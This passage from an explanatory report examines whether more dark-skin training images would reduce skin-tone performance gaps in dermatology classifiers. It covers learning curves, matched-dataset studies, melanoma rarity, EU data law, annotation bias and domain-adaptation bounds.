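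In their income data, the difference between men's and women's false negative rates shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves implied that, even with unlimited data, a gap of about four percentage points would remain in false negative rates and eight in false positive rates. For another dataset, used to predict book ratings from review text, they estimated that more reviews of books by authors of the less represented gender could remove the gap entirely. Neither dataset contained images, but the method is the same for a lesion classifier.

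The weak point is extrapolation. Here is the invented curve beside another that has no floor at all:

| Dark-skin training images | 0.10 + 0.71/√*n* | 0.65/*n*^0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| 20 | 25.9% | 26.5% |
| 50 | 20.0% | 20.1% |
| 200 | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| 5,000 | 11.0% | 5.0% |

The curves are less than one percentage point apart between 10 and 50 training images, but at 5,000 one predicts more than twice the error of the other. The developer has only 60 dark-skin test images, so each measured error rate is uncertain by about ten points either way. Repeating the training doesn't reduce this uncertainty because the test images stay the same. The developer therefore can't tell from these data whether the error has a floor at 10% or no floor.

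Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, ran into this problem with real skin lesions. They added a term to the formula for the total number of training images, since one group's images can also teach a classifier something about another group:

error = σ² / *n*(group)^p + τ² / *n*(total)^q + δ

Rolf and colleagues fitted the curve to images from a large public archive of skin lesions, grouping patients by age (under 55, and 55 or over) and measuring error as one minus AUROC. Adding images of younger patients barely reduced the error for older patients, but the error for younger patients did fall as the total number of images grew. The fitted floor, meaning the error that would remain however many images were added, was practically zero for both groups. This would mean that a classifier trained on enough images could rank every malignant lesion above every benign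 one. That is implausible for photographs, so the data were probably insufficient to determine the floor. Rolf and colleagues found that a range of parameter values fitted about equally well, and they advise comparing the fit with those of other types of curve.

They also fitted the lesion curves only to training sets with at least 200 images from the group, four times as many as the hypothetical developer has. The recommended mix was unstable even with much larger pilot samples. In an experiment on book reviews, they drew ten random pilot samples with 2,500 reviews per genre and used the fitted curves to choose the mix for a new training set of 20,000. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 14%.

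A short curve can still help a developer decide whether to collect more images. If the error is falling steeply between 30 and 50 images, another 50 will probably help, wherever the error eventually levels off. This forecast holds only if the new images resemble the old ones in camera, diagnoses and labelling. The developer of the variant classifier with no dark-skin images can't fit a curve because there are no data points.

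### Skin tone or disease mix

A learning curve can show that error is falling without showing which feature of the new images reduced it. Dark-skin images often come from different clinics, so adding them also adds new diseases and cameras to the dataset. To isolate the effect of skin tone, a study has to hold disease and camera constant.

The best-known attempt in dermatology is the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset (DDI), which Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021) described in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*. They searched ten years of biopsy records at Stanford for lesions on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) and matched each one to a lesion on light skin (types I and II). The matched lesions had the same diagnosis where possible, came from patients of the same gender and similar age, and were photographed within the same three-year period. The early version had 208 light-skin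 and 207 dark-skin images, with almost equal numbers of malignant lesions in each group.

They then tested three classifiers of the time, without retraining them:

| Classifier | AUROC on its original test | DDI, light skin | DDI, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Trained on HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three did worse on dark skin, and an AUROC of 0.50 is no better than guessing. At its usual threshold, DeepDerm caught 69% of the malignant lesions on light skin and 23% on dark skin, a difference far too large to be chance. But every classifier's AUROC also fell by at least 0.20 on light skin, which is more than the gap between skin tones. DDI contains uncommon diseases and lesions ambiguous enough for a doctor to biopsy. Its images are ordinary clinical photographs, while those in HAM10000 were taken through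 a dermatoscope.

When Daneshjou and colleagues removed the uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap in AUROC disappeared (0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark), but the other two classifiers' gaps remained. Daneshjou and colleagues note that ModelDerm's training images came from both Caucasian and Asian patients, while the other two classifiers' images came mainly from Caucasian patients. This fits the idea that varied training data help, but the evidence is weak because there are only three classifiers and they differ in many ways.

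They also retrained DeepDerm with three methods meant to make a classifier work equally well across groups. The gap hardly changed, and they concluded that the data was the limit. This is limited evidence because the training images had no skin-type labels. The methods had to use the source of each image as a stand-in, and they could have failed for that reason alone. They would also have failed if the gap were due to noise. A later experiment tested the explanation more directly by training existing classifiers further on diverse images. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, this reduced the gap, so at least part of it was not irreducible error.

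Kunwor and colleagues used the larger final version of DDI, with 656 images, and found no consistent disadvantage for dark skin. Their result differs from that of Daneshjou and colleagues partly because Daneshjou and colleagues tested classifiers as their developers left them, whereas Kunwor and colleagues measured the gap that remained after some training on tone-balanced data. They took four existing networks, froze the features that each one computes, and trained a new final layer on part of DDI, using similar numbers of dark-skin and light-skin images, before testing on the rest.

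They used the same method to measure the effect of unfamiliar diseases. The table shows balanced accuracy, with the tone gap taken between the best and worst of three skin-type groups:

| Source of the features | Cancer images | Other conditions | Drop | Tone gap on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on skin cancer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
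| MONET (dermatology) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 (general images) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

For the cancer-trained network, the change of disease clearly lowered the score more. The network scored 0.21, close to the 0.14 expected from guessing among the seven categories. This looks like bias in Chen and colleagues' sense. The final layer scored 0.19 with only ten labelled examples per category, so thousands more labels had barely helped. The frozen features had lost the information that separates eczema from a fungal infection.

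For DINOv3, the tone gap is larger than the drop from the change of disease, so Kunwor and colleagues' results don't support their claim that disease dominates for all four networks. The columns also use different scales, because a guess is right far more often with DDI's two classes than with the seven or eight of the other tasks. As a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, the cancer-trained network lost 49% to the change of disease and had a tone gap of 28%, while DINOv3 lost 20% and had a tone gap of 36%.

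The tone gaps are uncertain because the test groups were small. If about a quarter of the images were malignant, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.12 between the best and worst of three groups, even for a network that was equally accurate on all of them. The reported gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 are close to that. A best-minus-worst difference can't be negative, so the fact that their confidence intervals all lie above zero isn't evidence of a real gap. The study gives good reason to worry about unfamiliar diseases, but it is weak evidence about skin tone in either direction. It also didn't separately test unfamiliar diseases on dark skin, where the two problems might make each other worse.

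Other evidence also suggests that disease mix is a major cause of failure. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in a 2019 international challenge, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0% on a familiar benchmark to 58.8% on more realistic data. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly hard to classify.

Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, looked for the causes of a Google model's errors. They tested the model, which had been trained on 41,290 cases, on 2,500 new cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top three diagnoses included the one preferred by a panel of dermatologists. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each of several factors was associated with correct answers while holding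 the others fixed, including age, sex, skin type, category of condition, image quality and how much the panel disagreed. Several categories of condition were associated with the model's errors, but age, sex and skin type were not.

The finding on skin type rests on only 63 cases of types V or VI, and another 536 cases had no recorded type. A simple comparison of those 63 cases with the 724 of types I and II would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap were at least about 16 points. The panel also worked from photographs and case histories. If the panel's dermatologists tend to make the same mistakes on dark skin as those who labelled the training data, the evaluation would count the model as correct when it repeated those mistakes.

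The evidence about disease is better, because the team also changed the mix of conditions and measured the effect. When they resampled the new cases to match the mix in the training data, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 83.6% on photographs taken by clinicians, and from 70.7% to 79.1% on those taken by patients. The model had scored 82.6% on its original test set, so disease mix seems to explain nearly all of the drop. But when the team resampled the original test set to match the new clinics, accuracy fell only to 78.9%, less than half of the drop, so something else probably changed between the two settings as well.

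### Proportional and equal samples

Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Representativity*, argue that making the training set match the population isn't enough to avoid the problem. They estimate that about 5% of HAM10000 shows darker skin, which they consider proportional to how rarely skin cancer occurs in darker-skinned people. HAM10000 has no skin-tone labels, so nobody can check that share exactly. They trained five networks on the dataset and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, 107 of skin types I to III and 58 of types IV to VI.

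Predictive Representativity, a proposed measure, compares a model's performance on a subgroup with its performance on everyone. In its practical form, it is the subgroup's score minus the overall score. For the network ResNet-50, precision (the share of "malignant" answers that are correct) was 0.78 overall, 0.90 on lighter skin and 0.48 on darker skin, so the measure is +0.12 for lighter skin and −0.30 for darker skin.

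Most of this gap comes from the mix of lesions in the test set. The published rates imply that 79 of the 107 lighter-skin lesions were malignant, but only 19 of the 58 darker-skin ones. When a smaller share of lesions is malignant, more of the classifier's "malignant" answers will be false alarms, even if it works equally well on both groups. If the darker-skin group had the same share of malignant lesions as the lighter-skin group, its precision would have been about 0.84.

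A smaller gap may remain. ResNet-50 correctly identified 79% of malignant lesions and 59% of benign ones on darker skin, compared with 89% and 71% on lighter skin. Neither difference was statistically significant. Four of the five networks caught fewer cancers on darker skin, and all five raised more false alarms there, but they shared the same training and test images, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be. The study also didn't vary the number of dark-skin images, so it can't show how much adding more would help.

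Learning curves give a clearer reason to doubt proportional sampling. Rolf and colleagues show that if every group's error falls at the same rate, the mix that minimises average error across the population gives small groups more than their proportional share, because a group's first images improve a classifier more than later ones do. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, a group's best share is proportional to its population share raised to the power of two-thirds. If 5% of patients have dark skin, about 12% of the training images should then show dark skin, which is 123 images in a set of 1,000 instead of 50. This calculation minimises only average error, and a developer who cares most about the worst-off group might include even more of that group's images.

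Training on equal numbers of images from each group can test whether one group is harder to classify. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one model on 150 light-skin images and another on 150 images of Fitzpatrick types IV and V to distinguish two skin cancers, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. The light-skin model did better, and Aggarwal concluded that dark skin needs more images for equal performance. But each test had only 30 images, and the scores correspond to 17 correct answers for the light-skin model and 15 for the other, which is no better than guessing. The design is sensible, but it needs models that clearly outperform guessing and far larger test sets.

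Tjiu and Lu attribute the lower AUROC on darker skin in their pooled studies to unbalanced training data. Pooling published results can show that a gap is common, but not whether it comes from a shortage of images or from differences in disease or image quality.

### Balanced training sets in face recognition

Face recognition has datasets large enough to run the experiment properly, although they group people by ethnicity rather than skin tone. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) used a training set with about 300,000 images of 7,000 people from each of four groups. They trained one network on all four groups and four more with one group left out of each. They then tested how well each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs per group.

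| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 92.9% | 93.3% | 95.7% | 94.0% |
| No African faces | 80.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| No Caucasian faces | 91.9% | 92.8% | 90.9% | 93.1% |

When the training set had no African faces, accuracy was 14.6 points lower on African faces than on Caucasian faces. Adding the 7,000 African people, which made the groups equal in number, closed most of the gap but left 2.8 points. A single balanced training set gives only one point on each group's learning curve, so it can't show whether more faces would shrink the remaining gap.

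One possible explanation is that White faces are easier to tell apart. *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier* (2020) reports an experiment with the same training and test collections in which accuracy was higher on White faces than on Black and East Asian ones, even though the training set had no White people. But when Huber and colleagues left White faces out of training, accuracy on that group was the lowest of the four. The two teams used different networks and training methods, so the apparent advantage of White faces may depend on the model.

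If groups have different learning curves, equal numbers of faces from each need not be the best choice. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) tested many mixes drawn from the same collection, and some uneven mixes produced smaller differences in accuracy between groups than the balanced one. For example, using slightly more African faces than faces from the other groups made accuracy more even without lowering the average.

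An unbalanced training set doesn't always put the smaller group at a disadvantage. *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019) examined a network whose training set had an estimated five or six Caucasian people for every African-American. The network separated matching from non-matching pairs at least as well for African-Americans as for Caucasians, although false match rates at a fixed threshold could still differ between the two groups.

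The photographs in the test set may also cause part of a gap. Wu (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, points out that developers usually call a test set balanced when each group has the same number of people and images. These numbers don't drive matching accuracy, and even when they are equal, the groups' images can differ in properties that do affect it. On a new test set that controls for more of these properties, the leading models of the time were still least accurate on Asian women and most accurate on White men.

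## Why representative data may not be obtainable

Even when a learning curve suggests that more images of dark skin would help, the developer may have trouble getting them. The disease may be too rare, the patients may never be photographed, or the law may limit what a hospital can share. Sometimes collecting the images seems impossible but could be done with enough money.

### How rare melanoma is on dark skin

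US cancer registries record race, not skin tone, so race is a rough proxy here. *Melanoma Among Non-Hispanic Black Americans* (Culp and Lunsford, 2019) reports 1,795 new cases from 2011 to 2015, an average of 359 a year, or 1.0 per 100,000 people. The National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* gives a rate of 22.3 per 100,000 for Americans of all races in 2019–2023. The American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics* puts the lifetime risk of melanoma at about 1 in 33 for White Americans and 1 in 1,000 for Black Americans.

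At one case per 100,000 people a year, collecting 500 cases takes

500 × 100,000 = 50 million person-years

At a rate of 1 case per 100,000 person-years, finding 500 melanomas among Black Americans would take 50 million person-years, which could mean following 50 million people for one year or one million people for 50 years. At the rate for all races combined, it would take about 2.2 million person-years. Even the 325 melanomas needed to tell a detection rate of 88% from one of 80% would take 32.5 million person-years among Black Americans. CDC's *Incidence of Malignant Melanoma of the Skin* (2022) also reports that the rate among non-Hispanic Black Americans fell by 1.8% a year from 2009 to 2018, while the rate among non-Hispanic White Americans rose by 1.5% a year.

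Melanoma also tends to take a different form in Black patients. Among cases with a recorded type, 46% of those in Black patients were acral lentiginous melanoma, compared with 2% in White patients. This type grows on the palms, the soles and under the nails, and can look like a bruise. Its rate is about 0.2 per 100,000 people per year in both groups, so observing 500 cases in Black patients would require about 250 million person-years. A dataset made up mostly of melanomas from the backs and arms of light-skinned people therefore has few images of either dark skin or the places where a dark-skinned patient's melanoma often grows.

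Rarity is much less of an obstacle for harmless moles or eczema, so a developer can measure how often the classifier raises false alarms on dark skin long before they can measure how often it misses melanoma there.

### Who reaches the camera

A melanoma yields a usable image only if the patient sees a doctor, the doctor photographs the lesion, a pathologist examines a biopsy and the clinic can share the data. Suppose 80% of patients see a doctor, doctors photograph half of their lesions, 90% of those lesions have a usable biopsy record, and half of the patients agree to share their data. Only 18% of melanomas then yield a usable image (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5), and the required 50 million person-years rise to about 280 million. These percentages are invented, but a developer can replace them with figures from a real clinic.

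These steps also change which cases the developer sees. Culp and Lunsford found that melanoma was still confined to its original site at diagnosis in 55% of Black patients and 78% of White patients, and had spread to distant parts of the body in 16% of Black patients and 5% of White patients. Tod and Kellett studied 878 Black Africans with melanoma of the limbs in South Africa's public health sector. In 62% of cases the tumour was more than 4 mm deep, which is very advanced.

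Photographs of advanced melanomas are useful, but they can make a classifier look better than it is, because advanced melanomas are usually easier to recognise than early ones. A classifier tested mainly on advanced cases could have a high detection rate on dark skin and still miss the early melanomas that a screening tool is supposed to catch.

The biopsy step has a similar effect, because doctors biopsy the lesions that worry them. If they overlook some melanomas on dark skin, those cases either stay out of the dataset or enter it labelled as benign. *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets* (Wen, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 openly available datasets and found that a pathologist had confirmed the diagnosis for 69% of the images of malignant lesions but only 20% of all images. Requiring a biopsy for every image would fix the labels, but it would exclude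 the ordinary harmless moles that make up most of the lesions a classifier is used on in general practice. The Stanford dataset of biopsied lesions, described in the previous section, has this limitation.

Eleven of the 21 datasets came from routine care and two from research, all from specialist dermatology departments. Only 12 datasets reported their rules for including or excluding images. Wen and colleagues add that removing identifiable images, such as those showing faces or tattoos, can also bias a collection. More images from the same clinics won't correct these problems. If doctors never photograph faint early lesions on dark skin, the dataset will contain no examples of them, and overlap will fail for those lesions however large the dataset becomes.

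### Images without records

The 21 datasets held 106,950 images. Wen and colleagues found a recorded ethnicity for 1,415 of them (1.3%) and a Fitzpatrick skin type for 2,236 (2.1%). Another dataset, of 200 images, had only a summary of skin types, which put every image at type II or III. Of the resulting 2,436 images with known skin types, ten were type V and one was type VI. None of the images with a known ethnicity came from people of African, Afro-Caribbean or South Asian background.

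These numbers count only labelled images, though they are often read as a count of all dark-skin images. If types V and VI were as common among the other 104,514 images, there would be about 470 more. That estimate is very rough, because the labelled images came from three datasets made in Portugal and Brazil. The countries of origin suggest that dark skin was rare in the unlabelled images too. Of the 14 datasets with a stated country of origin, 11 came only from Europe, North America and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

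A developer who lacks tone labels can have people label the existing images by eye, which costs far less than photographing new patients. Tone is harder to judge in the thirteen datasets that contained only dermatoscope images, because these show a small patch of skin under the instrument's own light. Labeling is still worth trying before concluding that no suitable images exist. Attia and Mukherjee found 100 dark-skin images for their test in a large international archive, as the first section described.

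Wen and colleagues identified eight further datasets that required a fee, an institutional agreement or ethical approval. These held at least 63,687 images, but about 94% came from South Korea, so the restricted datasets would probably have added very few images of dark brown skin. A large image count can also hide how few people a dataset covers. Eight of the open datasets in the review reported how many people they included, and their 48,419 images came from only 5,130 people.

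Wen and colleagues last updated their search in September 2021, so their counts describe the datasets used to build many older classifiers but not the collections released since.

### Privacy and the law

Patients may have good reasons for not wanting to be in a dataset. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, argues that privacy protection and bias reduction can conflict. Privacy law assumes that people are safer when companies hold less data about them, but a system can still be used on people missing from its training data, and it may make more mistakes about them. Xiang gives the example of Nijeer Parks, a Black man who spent ten days in jail in 2019 after a faulty face recognition match. The case shows that a system's poor performance on a group doesn't stop people from using it on that group, though it doesn't prove that missing data caused the faulty match.

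IBM tried to address the problem with Diversity in Faces, a varied collection of photographs from Flickr. The photographs' copyright licences allowed reuse, but the people pictured had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Lawsuits followed against IBM, and against Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had also used the collection. IBM later ended its face recognition programme, partly because of the controversy, according to Xiang.

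Asking for consent avoids this problem but creates others. Paid volunteers tend to send posed photographs that look little like the scenes a camera records in use. European law protects privacy by letting people withdraw their consent later, but the company then has to keep more personal data so that it can find their pictures again. It is also unclear what withdrawal means for a model already trained on those pictures.

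Representative data may also be too expensive to collect. Xiang cites a cost of $6 for a single labelled image, and received quotes of up to $40 for more varied images with more detailed labels. She calculates that three genders, three age groups, five ancestries, five types of scene, three camera angles and two lighting conditions give 1,350 combinations. Ten images of each would cost between $81,000 and $540,000, which a large company could afford for a test set. Ten million training images at the same prices would cost $60 million to $400 million.

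The law also restricts the labels. European Union law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include health data and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. A photograph of an identifiable patient's lesion, labeled with its diagnosis, is health data even if no one has recorded the patient's skin tone. Xiang notes that company lawyers have often stopped teams from collecting sensitive data, even when the purpose was to check for bias.

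The EU has since allowed more organisations to use special-category data against bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The original Act allowed only the providers of high-risk systems to use the data for this purpose. The amendment replaces that rule, Article 10(5), with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as the providers and users of other AI systems.

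Article 4a has six conditions. The developer must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot serve the same purpose. It must apply technical limits on reuse and strong security, control and document who has access, and not share the data with any other party. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why using the data was strictly necessary.

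The ban on sharing makes it harder to gather enough images of rare diseases. Twenty hospitals with five dark-skin melanomas each could not pool their images under Article 4a. They would need another legal basis, such as consent, or would have to send the classifier to each hospital and collect only the results. The deletion rule could also leave the developer without a test set when the next version of the classifier is ready. Article 4a permits the use of data but doesn't require any hospital to provide images.

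People disagree about whether the new rule is too loose. The National Law Review reported that, while the rule was still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to limit such processing to what was strictly necessary and to define its scope clearly. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" and applies the same six conditions to everyone. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the network of digital-rights groups EDRi, still criticises the law for weakening or complicating the safeguards. Many more organisations may now handle such data, and for the developer of a lesion classifier, the EU rules are now less of an obstacle than the shortage of cases.

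### Labels that repeat the same omission

Even a large, lawful collection of dark-skin images can fail if the people labelling the images can't see the signs of disease. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, looked for this problem in SkinCon, a dataset in which dermatologists marked 48 visible features, such as redness or scale, as present or absent. Removing near-duplicates left 2,217 images, of which 1,176 showed light skin (Fitzpatrick types I and II) and 242 dark skin (types V and VI).

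Different diseases cause different amounts of redness, so a simple comparison of light and dark skin could be misleading. Li and colleagues therefore compared images of the same disease, using the model

log-odds(feature marked present) = α(disease) + β × dark

The variable "dark" is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. Each disease has its own baseline α, and all diseases share the same shift β for dark skin. The odds ratio is e^β, where 1 would mean no difference.

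The odds ratio for marking redness on dark skin compared with light skin was 0.17 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.23). If annotators marked redness on half of the light-skin images of a disease, this ratio means they would mark it on only about 15% of the dark-skin images. They marked pigment changes more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 for darkened patches and 4.5 for lightened ones. Raised bumps and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference. A second set of skin-type labels gave similar results.

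Li and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict these features and tested it on images it hadn't trained on. The odds ratio for redness was 0.25, but it fell to 0.17, the same as for the human annotations, when they converted the network's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions. They hadn't given the network any skin types, so it must have learned the pattern from the images, perhaps from skin colour itself.

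Li and colleagues tested three methods for finding wrong labels. Confident learning flags a label when a model trained without that image predicts a different one. Training dynamics tracks the model's confidence in the label during training. The third method uses the model's uncertainty. As a reference, they used a separate set of captions that dermatologists had checked. Of the 643 captioned images labelled in SkinCon as having no redness, 188 had captions that mentioned it. A good detector should rank those 188 as more likely to be mislabelled than the others.

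They compared the detectors with a baseline that never looks at the image. It knows only the name of the disease and how often SkinCon marks redness for that disease. The table gives each method's AUROC:

| Method | All images | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease name only | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Training dynamics | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Confident learning | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
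| Model's uncertainty | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

All three detectors did worse than the baseline. The dark-skin results come from only 121 images, but the differences across all images were too large to be due to chance. A likely explanation is that a model trained on data with omissions reproduces them, so no errors are apparent.

Changing the labels that the detectors flag could even make the labels worse. Among SkinCon images labeled as showing redness, confident learning flagged the label as suspicious about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin. Among images labeled as not showing redness, it flagged the label only about half as often on dark skin as on light skin. Changing every flagged label would therefore tend to remove redness labels from images of dark skin and add them to images of light skin.

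Li and colleagues say the cause isn't settled. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so missed redness is the most plausible explanation for that pattern. But dark skin often develops darker patches after inflammation, so the difference in pigment changes may be partly real. Images of the same disease can also differ in stage, treatment, body site or lighting. When Li and colleagues used the captions to check directly whether SkinCon had missed more redness on dark skin, they had only 109 images, and the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81. The dermatologists who checked the captions had seen the same photographs, so they could have missed the same signs. They may also sometimes have mentioned redness because the disease usually causes it, which would favour the baseline.

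Whatever the cause, labelling ten times as many photographs in the same way would narrow the interval but not change the odds ratio. If the annotators did miss the redness, the developer needs a different source of labels, such as a doctor who examines the patient in person. Li and colleagues also recommend telling annotators how signs that involve colour look on dark skin. The problem is smaller for the melanoma classifier if its labels come from biopsies.

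### What recent collections obtained

The strongest objection to calling dark-skin images unavailable is that several teams have recently gone out and collected them.

Google and Stanford Medicine built the SCIN dataset by placing advertisements in Google's search results. People in the United States who were looking up skin problems could photograph their own skin and donate the pictures. In about eight months of 2023, the project collected roughly 10,000 images from 5,000 contributions, and about a third of the contributors described themselves as something other than White. Recruiting through a search engine avoids the selection that occurs in clinics but introduces another kind. Most contributors had rashes, infections or allergies, often only a few days old, so SCIN contains few tumours. Dermatologists diagnosed the conditions from the photographs, which exposes the dataset to the labelling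 problem that Li and colleagues describe.

DermaCon-IN contains about 5,450 images of some 3,000 patients at outpatient clinics in southern India, with diagnoses from dermatologists. Most people in India have brown skin, so ordinary clinics could provide these images without a search for minority patients. The dataset covers many common conditions, but it comes from one region and can't represent the darkest skin tones well.

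The PASSION project did something similar in sub-Saharan Africa, where dermatologists are very scarce. It gathered about 4,900 images of 1,650 patients and focused on four common childhood conditions: eczema, fungal infections, scabies and impetigo. Images of these conditions on dark skin therefore exist, but they offer the developer of a melanoma classifier almost nothing except examples of dark skin without melanoma.

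For faces, Xiang's team at Sony released FHIBE in 2025, a dataset of about 10,300 images of nearly 2,000 people from 81 countries and territories, who consented, were paid and can withdraw. This shows that the difficulties Xiang listed in 2022 can be overcome at a modest scale. But the dataset averages only about 25 people per country or territory. It is meant for testing systems for bias and is far too small to train a modern face recognition system.

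So the objection holds for common skin conditions and test sets of faces, but it is much weaker for melanoma on dark skin. None of the three skin collections was designed to find biopsied melanomas, and spending more on the same designs would yield few of them.

### Telling a costly collection from an impossible one

A developer can estimate how long a collection would take:

years = cases needed / (new cases per year × share that become usable images)

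The table applies this to the 325 melanomas in Black patients needed to detect an eight-point gap. It uses the American rate of one case per 100,000 and compares the invented 18% share from earlier with a 50% share that paid photographers and consent staff might achieve.

| Who collects | New cases per year | Usable share | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital network with 2 million Black patients | 20 | 18% | 90 |
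| The same network, with paid staff | 20 | 50% | 33 |
| Every US hospital | 359 | 18% | 5 |
| Every US hospital, with paid staff | 359 | 50% | 1.8 |

More funding can raise the usable share of cases, and agreements with other hospitals can raise the number of cases available, but neither changes how often the disease occurs. The hospital network therefore can't collect the data alone, though a national programme could at high cost. A developer who says the data can't be obtained should name the largest group of partners they considered.

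Old records can shorten the wait. Ten years of archives from the same network would cover about 200 melanomas, but only those photographed before surgery are usable, and the missing photographs can't be taken now. The developer should count the usable cases before planning a new collection, and check that their labels came from biopsies or examinations that could detect the disease.

The developer then has to compare the estimate with the date of the decision that depends on the data. If the classifier goes on sale next year, a five-year national collection is worth starting, but it can't support the decision to sell. If collection would still take several decades with every willing partner taking part, the developer should assume that the images will be missing for the product's whole life.

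## What can be guaranteed for a population with no labelled images

A better training method might make up for missing dark-skin images, but nobody can guarantee that it will without assuming something about how disease looks on dark skin.

### Two rules that fit the same data

In the variant of the invented lesion classifier, every labelled image shows light skin. Two rules for diagnosing a lesion from its photograph could give the same answer for every light-skin image and opposite answers for every dark-skin image. Both rules would fit the labelled data equally well, so the data can't show which one is correct.

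Now take any classifier, however the developer trained it. Its answer for each dark-skin image agrees with exactly one of the rules, so

dark-skin error if A is true + dark-skin error if B is true = 100%

A classifier that gets 10% of images wrong under rule A gets 90% wrong under rule B. Averaged over the two rules, every classifier is wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing at random. A larger network or a million more light-skin images would not change this.

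Rule B is absurd, since diagnoses don't all flip with skin tone, but ruling it out takes medical knowledge that the training images don't contain. Using that knowledge means making an assumption about dark skin. The argument also applies to less absurd rules. Suppose A and B disagree only about dark-skin lesions on the palms, soles and nails, and these make up 20% of the dark-skin images. The classifier's error rates on dark-skin images under the two rules then add up to at least 20%, so under at least one of the rules it gets at least 10% of those images wrong.

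*Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes that any guarantee covering every possible shift must either assume some structure or let the model decline to answer on some inputs.

### The domain-adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on one population, the source, and used on another, the target. Its best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every model *h* in a chosen family, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of one design,

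target error(*h*) ≤ source error(*h*) + ½*d* + λ

Here the source error is the error on light skin, which the developer can measure.

The divergence, *d*, measures how much the two sets of images differ for this family of models. Any two models disagree on some share of the light-skin images and some share of the dark-skin images. Half of *d* is the largest difference between those shares that any pair of models can produce. Calculating *d* requires no diagnoses. In practice, developers approximate it by training a classifier to tell light-skin images from dark-skin images. The full bound also allows for error in estimating *d* from a limited sample.

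The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family can achieve. If the best single model gets 5% of light-skin images and 8% of dark-skin images wrong, λ is 13%.

The proof compares *h* with that best shared model. On dark skin, *h* can be wrong only where the shared model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½*d* higher on dark skin than on light skin. On light skin, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

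For skin tone, the bound is usually too loose to help, because a network can easily distinguish the populations. Suppose one network in the family recognises skin tone correctly in 95% of images from each group, and another labels every image "light". They disagree on 95% of dark-skin images and 5% of light-skin ones, so ½*d* is at least 0.90. With a light-skin error of 10%, the bound on dark-skin error is then at least 100%, which rules nothing out. If dark-skinned patients make up 30% of the target population, ½*d* is at least 0.27 and the bound on overall error is at least 37% plus λ, which is no better than the 37% ceiling that simple arithmetic already gave.

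A developer can shrink *d* by training a network to compute similar features for both groups, but this can increase λ. Suppose each dark-skin image has a light-skin counterpart with identical features. If both have the same diagnosis, one model can get both right, and λ can be close to zero. If they have opposite diagnoses, as under rule B, every model gets one image in each pair wrong, and λ is 100%. The photographs are the same in both cases, so the developer needs diagnoses from the target population to know which case applies. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, gives a counterexample in which matching features and a low source error don't produce a low target error.

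Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without target labels, no method can guarantee low target error unless both the divergence and the joint error are small. This holds even under covariate shift, where each image keeps the same correct label. If either quantity may be large, then for any method and any number of images, there is a case in which the method has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the target images wrong.

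One of their constructions uses points on a line. The training points are the odd-numbered ones, all labelled 0, and the target points are the even-numbered ones, whose labels the learner never sees. Because the two sets alternate closely, a model that splits the line at one threshold can hardly separate them, so the divergence is small. Covariate shift also holds, because no point belongs to both sets and so none can have a different label in each. The even-numbered points could still all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1.

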